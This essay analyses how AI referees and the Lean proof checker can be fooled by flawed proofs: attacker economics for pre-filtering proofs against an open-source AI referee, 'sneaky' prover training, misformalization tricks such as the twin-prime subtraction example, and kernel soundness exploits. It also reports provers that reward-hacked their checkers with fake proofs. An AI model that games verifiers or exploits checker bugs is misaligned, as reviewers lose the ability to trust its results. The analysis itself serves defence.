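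If the twelve checks had been independent and each had a 50% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 times. Their failures were therefore probably related, as one would expect when similar models read the same text in the same way. An older model did find the error, which suggests that the search procedure mattered more than the model. But this is a single error, and Liu, who ran the successful check, is one of OSVerify's developers. Nobody has published a larger controlled comparison on research papers with the strongest models.

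An AI check costs little compared with an expert's time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper and uses less than a tenth of the weekly allowance on an AI subscription. At that rate, about 72 weekly allowances would cover all 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts.

### Errors in ordinary papers

Several benchmarks measure how many known errors a model can find when it reads a paper without hints. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most about one in sixteen of the errors a model reported matched a known one.

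Newer models do much better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open AI models, introduces MathErrataBench, a benchmark of 200 mathematical preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. Its 717 known issues come mainly from corrections that authors made in later versions. One issue is a formula presented as exact that holds only in a limit. Another is a simulation that can produce negative values for a quantity that must never be negative.

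GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, which could be fixed only with an essentially new proof or by giving up a major result. The next-best model found 54%. Astra found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers, and 72 issues, one of them serious, were found by none of the eleven models. On average, the models found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the claims in the surrounding text that went further than the mathematics supported.

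MathErrataBench does not penalize false alarms. Astra made about 15 reports per paper, or 3,000 in all, and these covered 555 of the known issues. Many of the other reports may have been right, since the papers' authors had not necessarily corrected every error, but nobody has counted how many were. An expert who had to check all 3,000 would save little time. The 5% limit in the OSVerify tests is therefore an important part of that result.

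Its errors are also honest ones that the authors later noticed. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead inserted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 altered papers. *K2-Horizon* criticizes this approach because it can produce errors that would not arise naturally. That matters less for studying sabotage, since a saboteur's errors need not look natural either. But the errors in *FLAWS* still did not come from a long search for ones that a referee will miss.

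### Proofs written to pass the referee

Researchers have trained AI systems to produce such errors on purpose, to build better checkers. In a prover–verifier game, a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, and the verifier learns to tell good arguments from bad. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI played this game with grade-school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure, though this was true of the helpful prover's solutions, while the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder for people to judge.

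A prover trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The experiments again used grade-school problems and did not measure whether people found the translations easier to check.

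*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that developers train the verifiers in these games on labels that mark which solutions are correct. Open conjectures have no such labels, so nothing corrects the verifier when it accepts a sneaky proof.

Without that correction, a prover learns whatever the checker rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this with a small example in which a language model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tests only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair right gets the same reward as a perfect answer, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to get the first five right. Because the correct answers are known, the experiment can measure real improvement separately from improvement at passing the check.

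The same thing has happened by accident in mathematics. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to write formal proofs. Its success rate shot up around the 80th step of training because it had found loopholes in the program that decided whether a proof counted, and was passing with fake proofs. The loopholes were specific faults in a program, so the developers could repair them. They then resumed training from the same step, and the fake proofs largely stopped. A language model's blind spots are much harder to list, although *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

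An attacker might not need to train anything. OSVerify is open source, so anyone can run it on a batch of flawed proofs and submit only those that pass. If it stops 62% of flawed research proofs, 38% get through. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $12 a proof in June, so each proof that passed would cost about $32, plus the cost of running the referee. If an editor then ran the same referee on the submissions, it would pass nearly all of them instead of stopping 62%, because the attacker had already removed the ones it rejects.

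This selection can also happen without an attacker. Some AI systems for mathematics generate lemmas in bulk and keep the ones their verifier accepts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* compares the buildup of false lemmas accepted by a weak verifier to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a computer with requests.

### Whether defenders can outspend the attacker

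Defenders can also use more computing power, but repeating judgments brings limited gains. In the First Proof tests, Nie and colleagues raised the number of validation votes from 10 to 30. When OSVerify was not allowed to reject any valid proof, the share of flawed proofs it caught rose from 39% to 57%. When it was allowed to reject 10% of valid proofs, a few votes already gave most of the benefit. Splitting proofs into smaller pieces also stopped helping after a while. If a proof is one of the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, where nobody can locate the false step, the first stage may never propose the right error for the validator to confirm.

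Using a different referee should help more, especially one that the attacker cannot test against. But AI referees miss some of the same errors, so a second one would probably stop a smaller share of the flawed proofs that OSVerify had passed than of flawed proofs in general. On MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra found 555 issues alone, and adding ten other models raised the total only to 645. An attacker with access to several public models could look for errors like the 72 that all eleven missed.

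Defenders can also test AI referees on proofs they know to be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which models try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so a journal could use these proofs to measure how often its referee misses errors, without asking an expert to read them. If a lemma is false, a referee may also be able to find a counterexample and have Lean confirm it. *Honesty Is a Race* mentions recent work that trains models in this way. The confirmed counterexamples supply some of the reliable labels that open problems otherwise lack.

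The costs still favour the attacker in the short run. Suppose someone wants to get 1,000 flawed proofs of First Proof length past a filter, at $12 an attempt. If the filter stops 90% of attempts, the attacker needs 10,000 of them, which cost $120,000, again without the cost of running the referee. At the pace of First Proof's referees, one specialist would need about six years to read the 1,000 proofs that got through. If the filter stopped 99%, the attacker would spend $1.2 million, and the attack would look much less attractive. No AI referee has shown such a rate on research proofs, even on ones that nobody had selected to fool it.

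The advantage shifts to defenders over time because they can recheck a flawed proof with every new model, while the attacker can't change its text after submission. The Manin draft passed twelve checks and failed the thirteenth, and one precise objection is enough for an expert to act on. More computing is therefore likely to hurt an attacker who needs a false theorem to stay in the literature for ten years, though it is likely to help one who wants to waste specialists' time this year.

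## Formal proofs of the wrong statement

An attacker who has to submit formal proofs can't hide a false step in them, but can attach a valid proof to a misformalization, a formal statement that differs from the one it is named after. Buzzard's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem turned a true statement into a false one. An attacker would prefer an error that replaces a hard claim with an easy one.

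### An easy proof of the twin prime conjecture

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It resisted number theorists for more than a century. Another way to put it is that for every N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. Squaring the difference means that it doesn't matter which prime is larger. In Lean this becomes:

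```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4 := by sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and". The Lean version seems to match the English phrase by phrase, but because p and q are natural numbers, Lean uses a subtraction that never goes below zero. If q is larger than p, then p − q is 0, whereas a mathematician would expect a negative number.

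For N = 113, we can choose the primes p = 127 and q = 131. They differ by 4, so the square of their difference should be 16, which is too large. In Lean, however, 127 − 131 is 0, and 0² is less than 4. The same trick works for every N because Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so we can pick any prime p above N and then any prime q above p. Mathlib includes Euclid's theorem, so the proof takes only a few lines. The kernel accepts the proof, an independent checker would too, and it uses no unusual axioms. The author can repair the statement by writing `((p : ℤ) - q) ^ 2`, which makes Lean subtract integers, but the statement is then as hard to prove as the real conjecture.

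A theorem can also become trivial because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an example from the public collection it describes, which is run from Google DeepMind and contains open and solved problems stated in Lean. One contributor defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. A polynomial's coefficients above its degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true because there were none.

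### Where the faults come from

The collection now has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Its contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts by origin.

| What went wrong | Number corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator lost or altered a condition | 140 | a graph problem with its vertices fixed in advance |
| A Lean type or operation behaved unexpectedly | 103 | the polynomials with odd coefficients |
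| Lean grouped the symbols differently | 9 | a misplaced bracket in Erdős problem 1054 |
| The source left a convention unsaid | 23 | "for large N" in a problem of Ben Green's |
| The source misreported the problem | 15 | a missing "at most" in Erdős problem 918 |
| The source had a mathematical mistake | 1 | a missing upper limit in Erdős problem 728 |

In 252 of the 291 cases, the source was accurate and the fault arose in translation. In the graph problem, Erdős problem 944, the fault came from outside the theorem. The problem is whether, for every k from 4 upwards, there are graphs with certain properties that need k colours. Lean lets an author declare objects and assumptions near the top of a file, then adds them to later theorems that use them. This file had declared a set of vertices V, so the Lean version required suitable graphs on every possible V, even a single vertex, which never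 needs more than one colour. An author can bring in an unwanted assumption in the same way. A reader won't see it in the theorem's own lines, but can ask Lean to print the full statement.

The other 39 faults were already in the original statements before anyone translated them into Lean. For example, Green asks whether, given two sets of whole numbers up to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some sum of a member of each must be composite. If N is 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green obviously meant large N, but a literal translation is false.

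Erdős problem 728, as published, was too easy. It asks for numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed some fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of log n. If a and b both equal n, the two products are equal, so the first divides the second. The intended problem also had an upper limit on a + b, which rules this out. A Lean expert could translate the published version perfectly and still have the wrong problem, and only someone who knew the subject would be likely to notice.

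The 291 corrections include only faults that somebody noticed. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found that 14 were unfaithful, although people with Lean and mathematical expertise review every contribution. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial proof. Only these three would help an attacker. If 3% of the open conjectures were also too weak, that would be about 49 conjectures. That is a guess, since the audit covered solved problems and supporting lemmas. Open conjectures could be worse, because nobody has tested their statements by proving them.

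### What AI provers found

Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its system for finding Lean proofs, on the collection to try to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. A quick proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to check whether the formal statement matches the problem.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) tested a stronger system, AlphaProof Nexus. A language model writes a proof, revises it in response to Lean's error messages, and can hand smaller goals to AlphaProof. The system attempted 353 Erdős problems from the collection and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

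Two of the nine had needed a correction. Problem 125 concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the set of these sums has positive density. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit doesn't always exist, so a "no" for natural density only requires showing that the share doesn't settle at a positive value. The lower density, which always exists, is the lowest value that the share keeps coming close to. A "no" for lower density is harder to prove, because the share has to come arbitrarily close to zero again and again. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for natural density. The problem's wording was then changed to "lower density", and the system proved that version too. The same happened with Problem 741(i), whose wording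 was changed to "upper density".

The system also solved the wrong version of problem 57 on Green's list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. It proved a result for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers then found a possible counterexample numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

Sometimes a faulty statement does no harm. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, another AI prover, on Erdős problem 124, whose Lean statement mistakenly included an extra condition. An extra condition makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof never used the condition, so it also worked without it.

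All these people wanted to find the faults and published them. An attacker could run the same search and keep the results secret. Each weak statement would have a valid proof, a famous name and a respected third party as its author.

### Definitions deep in a file

The faults in problems 125 and 728 were in the statements themselves, where a careful reader looks first. A fault in a definition is harder to find, especially if the statement depends on that definition only through other definitions.

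A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the starting point is at most C·nᵈ, for some constants C and d. A definition in *Formal Conjectures* required this bound to hold for every natural number n, including 0. Within 0 steps there is one element, the starting point, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. So d had to be 0, which meant the group could have at most C elements, and only finite groups met the definition.

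Mikhail Gromov proved the deep theorem that every finitely generated group with polynomial growth contains a nilpotent subgroup (a particularly orderly kind) large enough for finitely many shifted copies to cover the whole group. For finite groups this is trivial, since the one-element subgroup works. Someone could state Gromov's theorem correctly in one line, using the faulty definition, and prove it in a few more. The only sign of the error would be that the definition, further up the file, allowed n to be 0.

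Lean's default values cause similar trouble. A Lean function has to return something for every input, so the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. Bastounis and colleagues use this in a small file that defines a number as the least n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean sets the number to 0 without a warning, and the file then proves a theorem about it.

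A formal statement can use a correct definition that doesn't fit the problem. Erdős problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes, each a shifted copy of a subgroup. The first Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`, which, despite its name, only requires the pieces to generate the whole group when applied to subgroups, not to cover it. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1. To notice this, a reader would have to follow `Partition` back to a general definition about ordered structures and work out what it means for subgroups.

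The files are also getting longer. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations has about 230,000 lines, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November has about 17 million. Most of those lines are proof, which nobody needs to read. A program can pick out the definitions that the final statement depends on, but a person still has to judge them. Each definition may look harmless on its own.

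Bastounis and colleagues worry that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could undermine everything built on it. That risk is serious for definitions, but a lemma with a misleading name does less damage because later proofs can use only its formal content.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow must stay smooth. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would count as a solution. In two of them, C and D, the flow can break down, and both allow an outside force to act on the fluid. In September 2026 OpenAI released a prose paper and a Lean proof of both statements.

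The main theorem in OpenAI's paper is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can drive a fluid from rest so that its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, although its energy stays bounded. The force and the motion stay within a bounded region. It follows that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time under this force, which is statement C. Statement D is the version for a flow that repeats in space. According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean files, the formal theorems are C and D, without the paper's detail about how the flow breaks down.

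One objection was that C is the wrong problem. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. Ten days after OpenAI announced its result, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre, at the University of Chicago, said that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid out the method, replied that every known fluid is under some outside force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved".

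Lean can't help if the written problem differs from the one experts care about. But Fefferman's official description explicitly allows the force, so this objection is really to that description, not to its translation into Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection, about the proof. One lemma in the prose paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean file bound the effect of pressure differently, with different arguments. The Lean file therefore doesn't confirm these parts of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept that it shows the main theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose is wrong.

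They show how such a mismatch can arise with a much simpler claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version of the argument. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The extra derivative probably doesn't matter for the Navier–Stokes theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. It could matter to someone applying the lemma to functions with fewer derivatives.

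*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites Bastounis and colleagues for a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one, but their examples concern lemmas and arguments within the proof, not the statement of the theorem. There is also good evidence that the statement is sound. OpenAI took it from *Formal Conjectures*, a collection run from a rival company, and changed only the imports, labels, namespace and notation. Nobody appears to have published a specific fault in it. Experts preferred the question of whether the flow can break down without any outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can. The proof comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but they had not released the numerical part when the *Notes* appeared, so outsiders could not yet check all of it.

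### Remedies and their limits

The Navier–Stokes case shows the value of having someone other than the prover write the statement. People have also checked formal proofs against statements already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, both for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, and for the Hopf problem, which concerns the six-dimensional sphere. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) asked the Lean forum how to tell whether a solution had altered the theorem. Members recommended programs such as Comparator, which matches a proof to a challenge file.

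This does a lot to protect against a flood of proofs of one famous conjecture. Experts have to audit the statement once, and a computer can then test a thousand proofs against it. But most new theorems aren't famous conjectures, and nobody will have stated them in advance. For a release like OpenAI's in October, someone would have had to write and check statements for 372 problems.

When a problem asks for a number or a formula, the prover also has to supply part of the statement. For example, if the question is the value of 1/2 × 2 and the prover fills in 0 as a natural number, Lean may treat the whole equation as one about natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0, and accept the answer. *Formal Conjectures* now specifies the kind of number before the prover answers. A person must still judge whether the answer is informative, since a prover could simply restate the question as a formula.

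Test lemmas, small facts that should be true if a definition is right, are a good way to catch faulty definitions. A lemma that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition, and a lemma that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the other. *Formal Conjectures* has 2,144 test statements, nearly all with proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues used tests when they had Google's Gemini model translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each definition gave the right first few terms before it could attempt the question. It proved 44 conjectures that people then confirmed were new and correctly stated.

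But a definition can pass its tests and still be wrong in cases they don't cover, and a deceiver would choose tests that it passed. Tests of definitions also don't catch a fault in the theorem itself, as in the twin prime example, where the definition of a prime is correct. A better check is to change the theorem into something false and see whether it still has a proof. If we replace the 4 with 0, the theorem should be false, because two different primes can't be zero apart, but the faulty version still has the same easy proof.

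An AI system can compare a formal statement with the original text, and *Formal Conjectures* uses several such systems to flag differences for people to review. AI checks alone have a poor record. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through these formalizations and could not find one without a fatal error.

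Using definitions from a shared library avoids much of this work, since many people have already read and used them. The developers of Lean run a leaderboard for AI formalization and want problems that need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. Research often needs more than that. *Formal Conjectures* has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that aren't yet in Mathlib, and adding material to Mathlib takes time. A correct library definition can also be the wrong one for a problem, as `Partition` was.

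So readers should be as suspicious of a new definition as they are of a new axiom. Lean already lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a submission could include a similar list of every new definition its statement depends on. For each one, the author would explain why no library definition would do, give some test lemmas and show an object that satisfies it. The list could omit definitions used only inside the proof. The author could also avoid some default values. For example, Lean has another way to define the least number with a given property, and it requires a proof that such a number exists.

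This would be slow for honest authors whose subjects are new to Lean. The 218 new definitions that Kallel counted in OpenAI's August collection would each have needed an explanation, although some might have turned out to be unnecessary. No automatic check can entirely replace this work. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of the form "the least n such that…", whether any such n exists. A journal can get around this limit by rejecting a paper whose author hasn't proved that the object exists.

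## False proofs that a proof checker accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry` placeholders, and Lean listed no axioms for it. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The proof exploited bugs in the checkers, so reading the formal statement carefully would not have revealed the problem.

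### The check that Lean's kernel skipped

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described what happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and Lean's release notes (2026) date the corrected version to the same day.

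The bug was in how the kernel handled definitions of new types. A Lean user can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a family tree could consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition uses the new type inside another type, the list, so the kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for the list. Some types also take an argument that doesn't affect what their members contain. The auxiliary type left out such arguments, so the kernel didn't check them, and a malformed expression in one could lead to a contradiction.

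Ordinary Lean files didn't trigger the bug, because the code that translates them for the kernel checks those arguments first. An attacker needed a metaprogram that bypassed this code. That is supposed to be harmless, since Lean is designed so that users only have to trust the kernel. But in this one place, the kernel relied on a check that only the untrusted code carried out. De Moura describes the problem as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic, so the developers could fix it by adding the check.

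### Why the second checker accepted it too

Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it accept the malformed expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. According to Breitner, AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs, so several turned up at once.

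In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory from August 2, Brossard (2026) concludes that independent rechecking was not sufficient against this flaw. De Moura thinks an independent kernel is still a safeguard, because the false proof needed a different bug in each checker, but that users have to keep both checkers up to date. His reading fits this case better, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

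Two checkers can also share a mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the official code. In August the developers fixed another bug, which had let the official kernel accept a false proof. According to Lean's release notes for August 21, nanoda had accepted the same proof, but the developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it. An attacker therefore sometimes needs only one bug to get past two checkers, and it is hard to know in advance which two will accept the same false proof.

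Lean4lean is also part of an attempt to prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a correctness proof for parts of the kernel and reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But the last parts left to cover include types defined inside other types, the kind that Kumar exploited.

### A publicity stunt that reviewers saw through

Kumar does not seem to have wanted to deceive people for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, which relies on Candle, a proof checker that has its own correctness proof. Everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

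Thomas, a Lean programmer at the Mathlib Initiative who wrote part of that essay, explains why such tricks tend to be fragile. A malformed definition has to get past every tool that examines it, not only the kernel. If someone writes Kumar's definition as ordinary source code and has Lean read it, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Lean's editor also fails when a user tries to inspect the definition. The commands for bypassing Lean's usual checks are distinctive enough that a text search may find them.

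These advantages shrink as files get longer. Thomas has bet that a fake wouldn't survive expert scrutiny for long, but he worries much more about an exploit buried in a very large file than one in a small file, since AI systems can write 100 million lines of code. Kumar's subject also helped expose his false proof. Most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true, so a disproof was bound to attract suspicious readers. A false proof of an obscure lemma that everybody believed would have attracted far fewer.

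### False proofs that never reached the kernel

The DeepSeek-Prover V2 proofs of 2025 also passed a faulty check, but Lean's kernel never checked them. Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, posted about the model on the Lean forum on April 30. Less than a day later, Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs in the paper did little except call a command that searches for a suitable lemma. When the command finds nothing, it fills the gap with `sorry`. Jason Rute noticed that one of the proofs also did not use most of the problem's assumptions.

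Rute (2025) later summarized the cause in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a bug in the front end could suppress the warning about `sorry`. Lean then neither stored the theorem nor sent it to the kernel, and DeepSeek's software counted a proof as successful when Lean reported no problem. The bug affected at least three proofs, two for problems from the Putnam competition and one for a problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Rute expected the correction to change the model's miniF2F score by less than one percentage point.

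Rute at first called this a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had worked correctly, and that the failure was DeepSeek's for not confirming that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Rute gave up the term but still thought the case important, because very few Lean users check their proofs with an external tool. Massot was right about the term, and the distinction affects which checks catch the error. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have exposed these proofs, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. The same command showed nothing wrong with Kumar's proof. Conversely, lean4checker would not have caught the DeepSeek error by itself, because it rechecks stored theorems and Lean had never stored this one.

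Training rewards an exploit as much as a correct proof, so a forum member called GasStationManager advised AI companies to use the strictest available checker during training instead of looking for fakes afterwards. Rute was surprised that DeepSeek's model had used the trick so rarely, since it could have "solved" any problem that way.

A later fault was in Lean's compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function that gave one answer under its logical definition and another when compiled. Using both answers together produced a contradiction, from which the security company "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor marked the proof as finished. But a proof can use the compiled answer only if its author tells Lean to trust the compiler, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Anyone who printed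 the proof's axioms would have seen four instead of the standard three. The Lean developers fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report, and the disagreement between the two answers within five days.

The kernel also runs on other software. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, found that a counter in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a program runs, could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Someone could turn that corruption into a proof of `False` even if every rule in the kernel was correct. The Lean developers fixed this in August and also began requiring a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could produce wrong results. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the memory bug did not affect it. A checker written in Lean would have helped less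 because it uses the same runtime as the official kernel.

### The AI search for bugs

Soundness bugs are much older than AI-written proofs. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, declines to gloat over the Collatz case because Isabelle and many other systems have had such bugs too. People now find them more quickly. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

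The March search found no bug in Lean, but it missed the Collatz bug. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable, so the bug was already there. Lean's clean result also doesn't show that Rocq was less reliable than Lean, because the number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked and with what tools. From July onwards, people looked at Lean with stronger models.

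Lean's release notes from July 22 to September 14 describe nine faults that allowed a false proof. This count excludes the GMP problem and another that the developers considered only a possible soundness issue.

| Release, 2026 | Faults fixed | Who found them | What would have exposed a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | one in the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| July 28 | the Collatz bug | Ramana Kumar | an up-to-date nanoda |
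| August 10 | three more soundness bugs | not named in the notes | Comparator for two, nanoda for the other |
| August 21 | two in the kernel, one in the runtime | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda for two, probably lean4lean for the other |
| September 14 | the text-handling fault | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | the list of axioms |

Four of the nine would not have fooled anyone who used Comparator or read the list of axioms. Lean's developers don't consider the July 22 bug a new danger, because a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could already get false proofs accepted in more direct ways. The Collatz bug was more serious because it got past even Comparator. Lean's notes for August 10 list another bug that could do the same, and recommend also using an external checker such as nanoda.

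Turning a bug into a false proof has also become easier. After Selsam reported that one of the kernel's results could depend on what it had processed earlier, an OpenAI agent produced two exploits from the report. Nanoda catches both, as does lean-inductive-models, a new tool by Breitner that translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checks the result.

De Moura's reaction to the Collatz case was "This is going to keep happening." The developers have since added checks to parts of the kernel where nobody had found a bug, for example on the rules it generates for reasoning about a new type. According to the release notes, the bugs Selsam found require a deliberately constructed input. These bugs therefore pose little risk to a mathematician who uses Lean only for their own proofs, but much more to a journal that accepts Lean files from strangers.

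### What one bug is worth to a flooder

A contradiction implies every statement, so an attacker with one working exploit can "prove" any conjecture, or its negation, with almost no extra work. In July, someone with Kumar's exploit could have released Lean "proofs" of a thousand correctly formalized open problems. An attacker who relies on misformalizations has to find a separate weak statement for each problem.

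But the thousand proofs would also fail together. Once someone adds the missing check to the kernel, a computer can recheck all thousand files and reject every one that depends on the bug, without a mathematician reading any of them. Gopinathan needed at most three days to isolate the Collatz bug, whereas referees working at First Proof's pace would need 1,500 days to read a thousand prose proofs with separate hidden flaws.

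A large flood would also reveal the bug sooner. Suppose that a reviewer who opens one of the files has a 5% chance of spotting the trick. The trick in a single file with one reviewer would probably go unnoticed. If 100 reviewers each opened one file, there would be an over 99% chance that at least one of them spotted it, which would be enough to expose the other 999 files. Anyone suspicious could also check whether the same method proves the opposite statement. A soundness bug is therefore more useful to someone with one important false theorem to hide, such as Timothy Chow's nation-state with a cryptographic design to promote, than to someone who wants to flood a field with papers.

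An attacker could save up several unpublished bugs and start a new flood after each fix. Nine faults in eight weeks suggest there are more to find. Such a campaign would mostly burden Lean's developers rather than specialists in the fields concerned, because the developers would have to find and fix each bug. It could still be disruptive if they couldn't keep up, or if mathematicians stopped trusting formal proofs in the meantime.

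A fix also protects only the people who install it. DeepSeek's version of Lean was about ten months old when its paper appeared, and newer versions no longer had the bug. Each Lean project specifies the version it was written for, so an attacker could submit a proof that requires an old, vulnerable version and claim this is for compatibility. Recipients can block this by choosing the version themselves, but they also need accurate warnings. Brossard's advisory said that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean's notes list a stable release with the fix dated five days before the advisory. On August 20, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) registered the Collatz bug as CVE-2026-72844 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Organizations that scan their systems for catalogued flaws should now be warned about old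 versions.

### Rechecking earlier proofs

After each fix, any proof that a vulnerable kernel accepted is a little less certain until someone rechecks it with the fixed kernel. Brossard advises organizations that use Lean for security-critical software to recheck all their existing proofs. The results may matter outside mathematics, because the highest grades of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, require formal verification.

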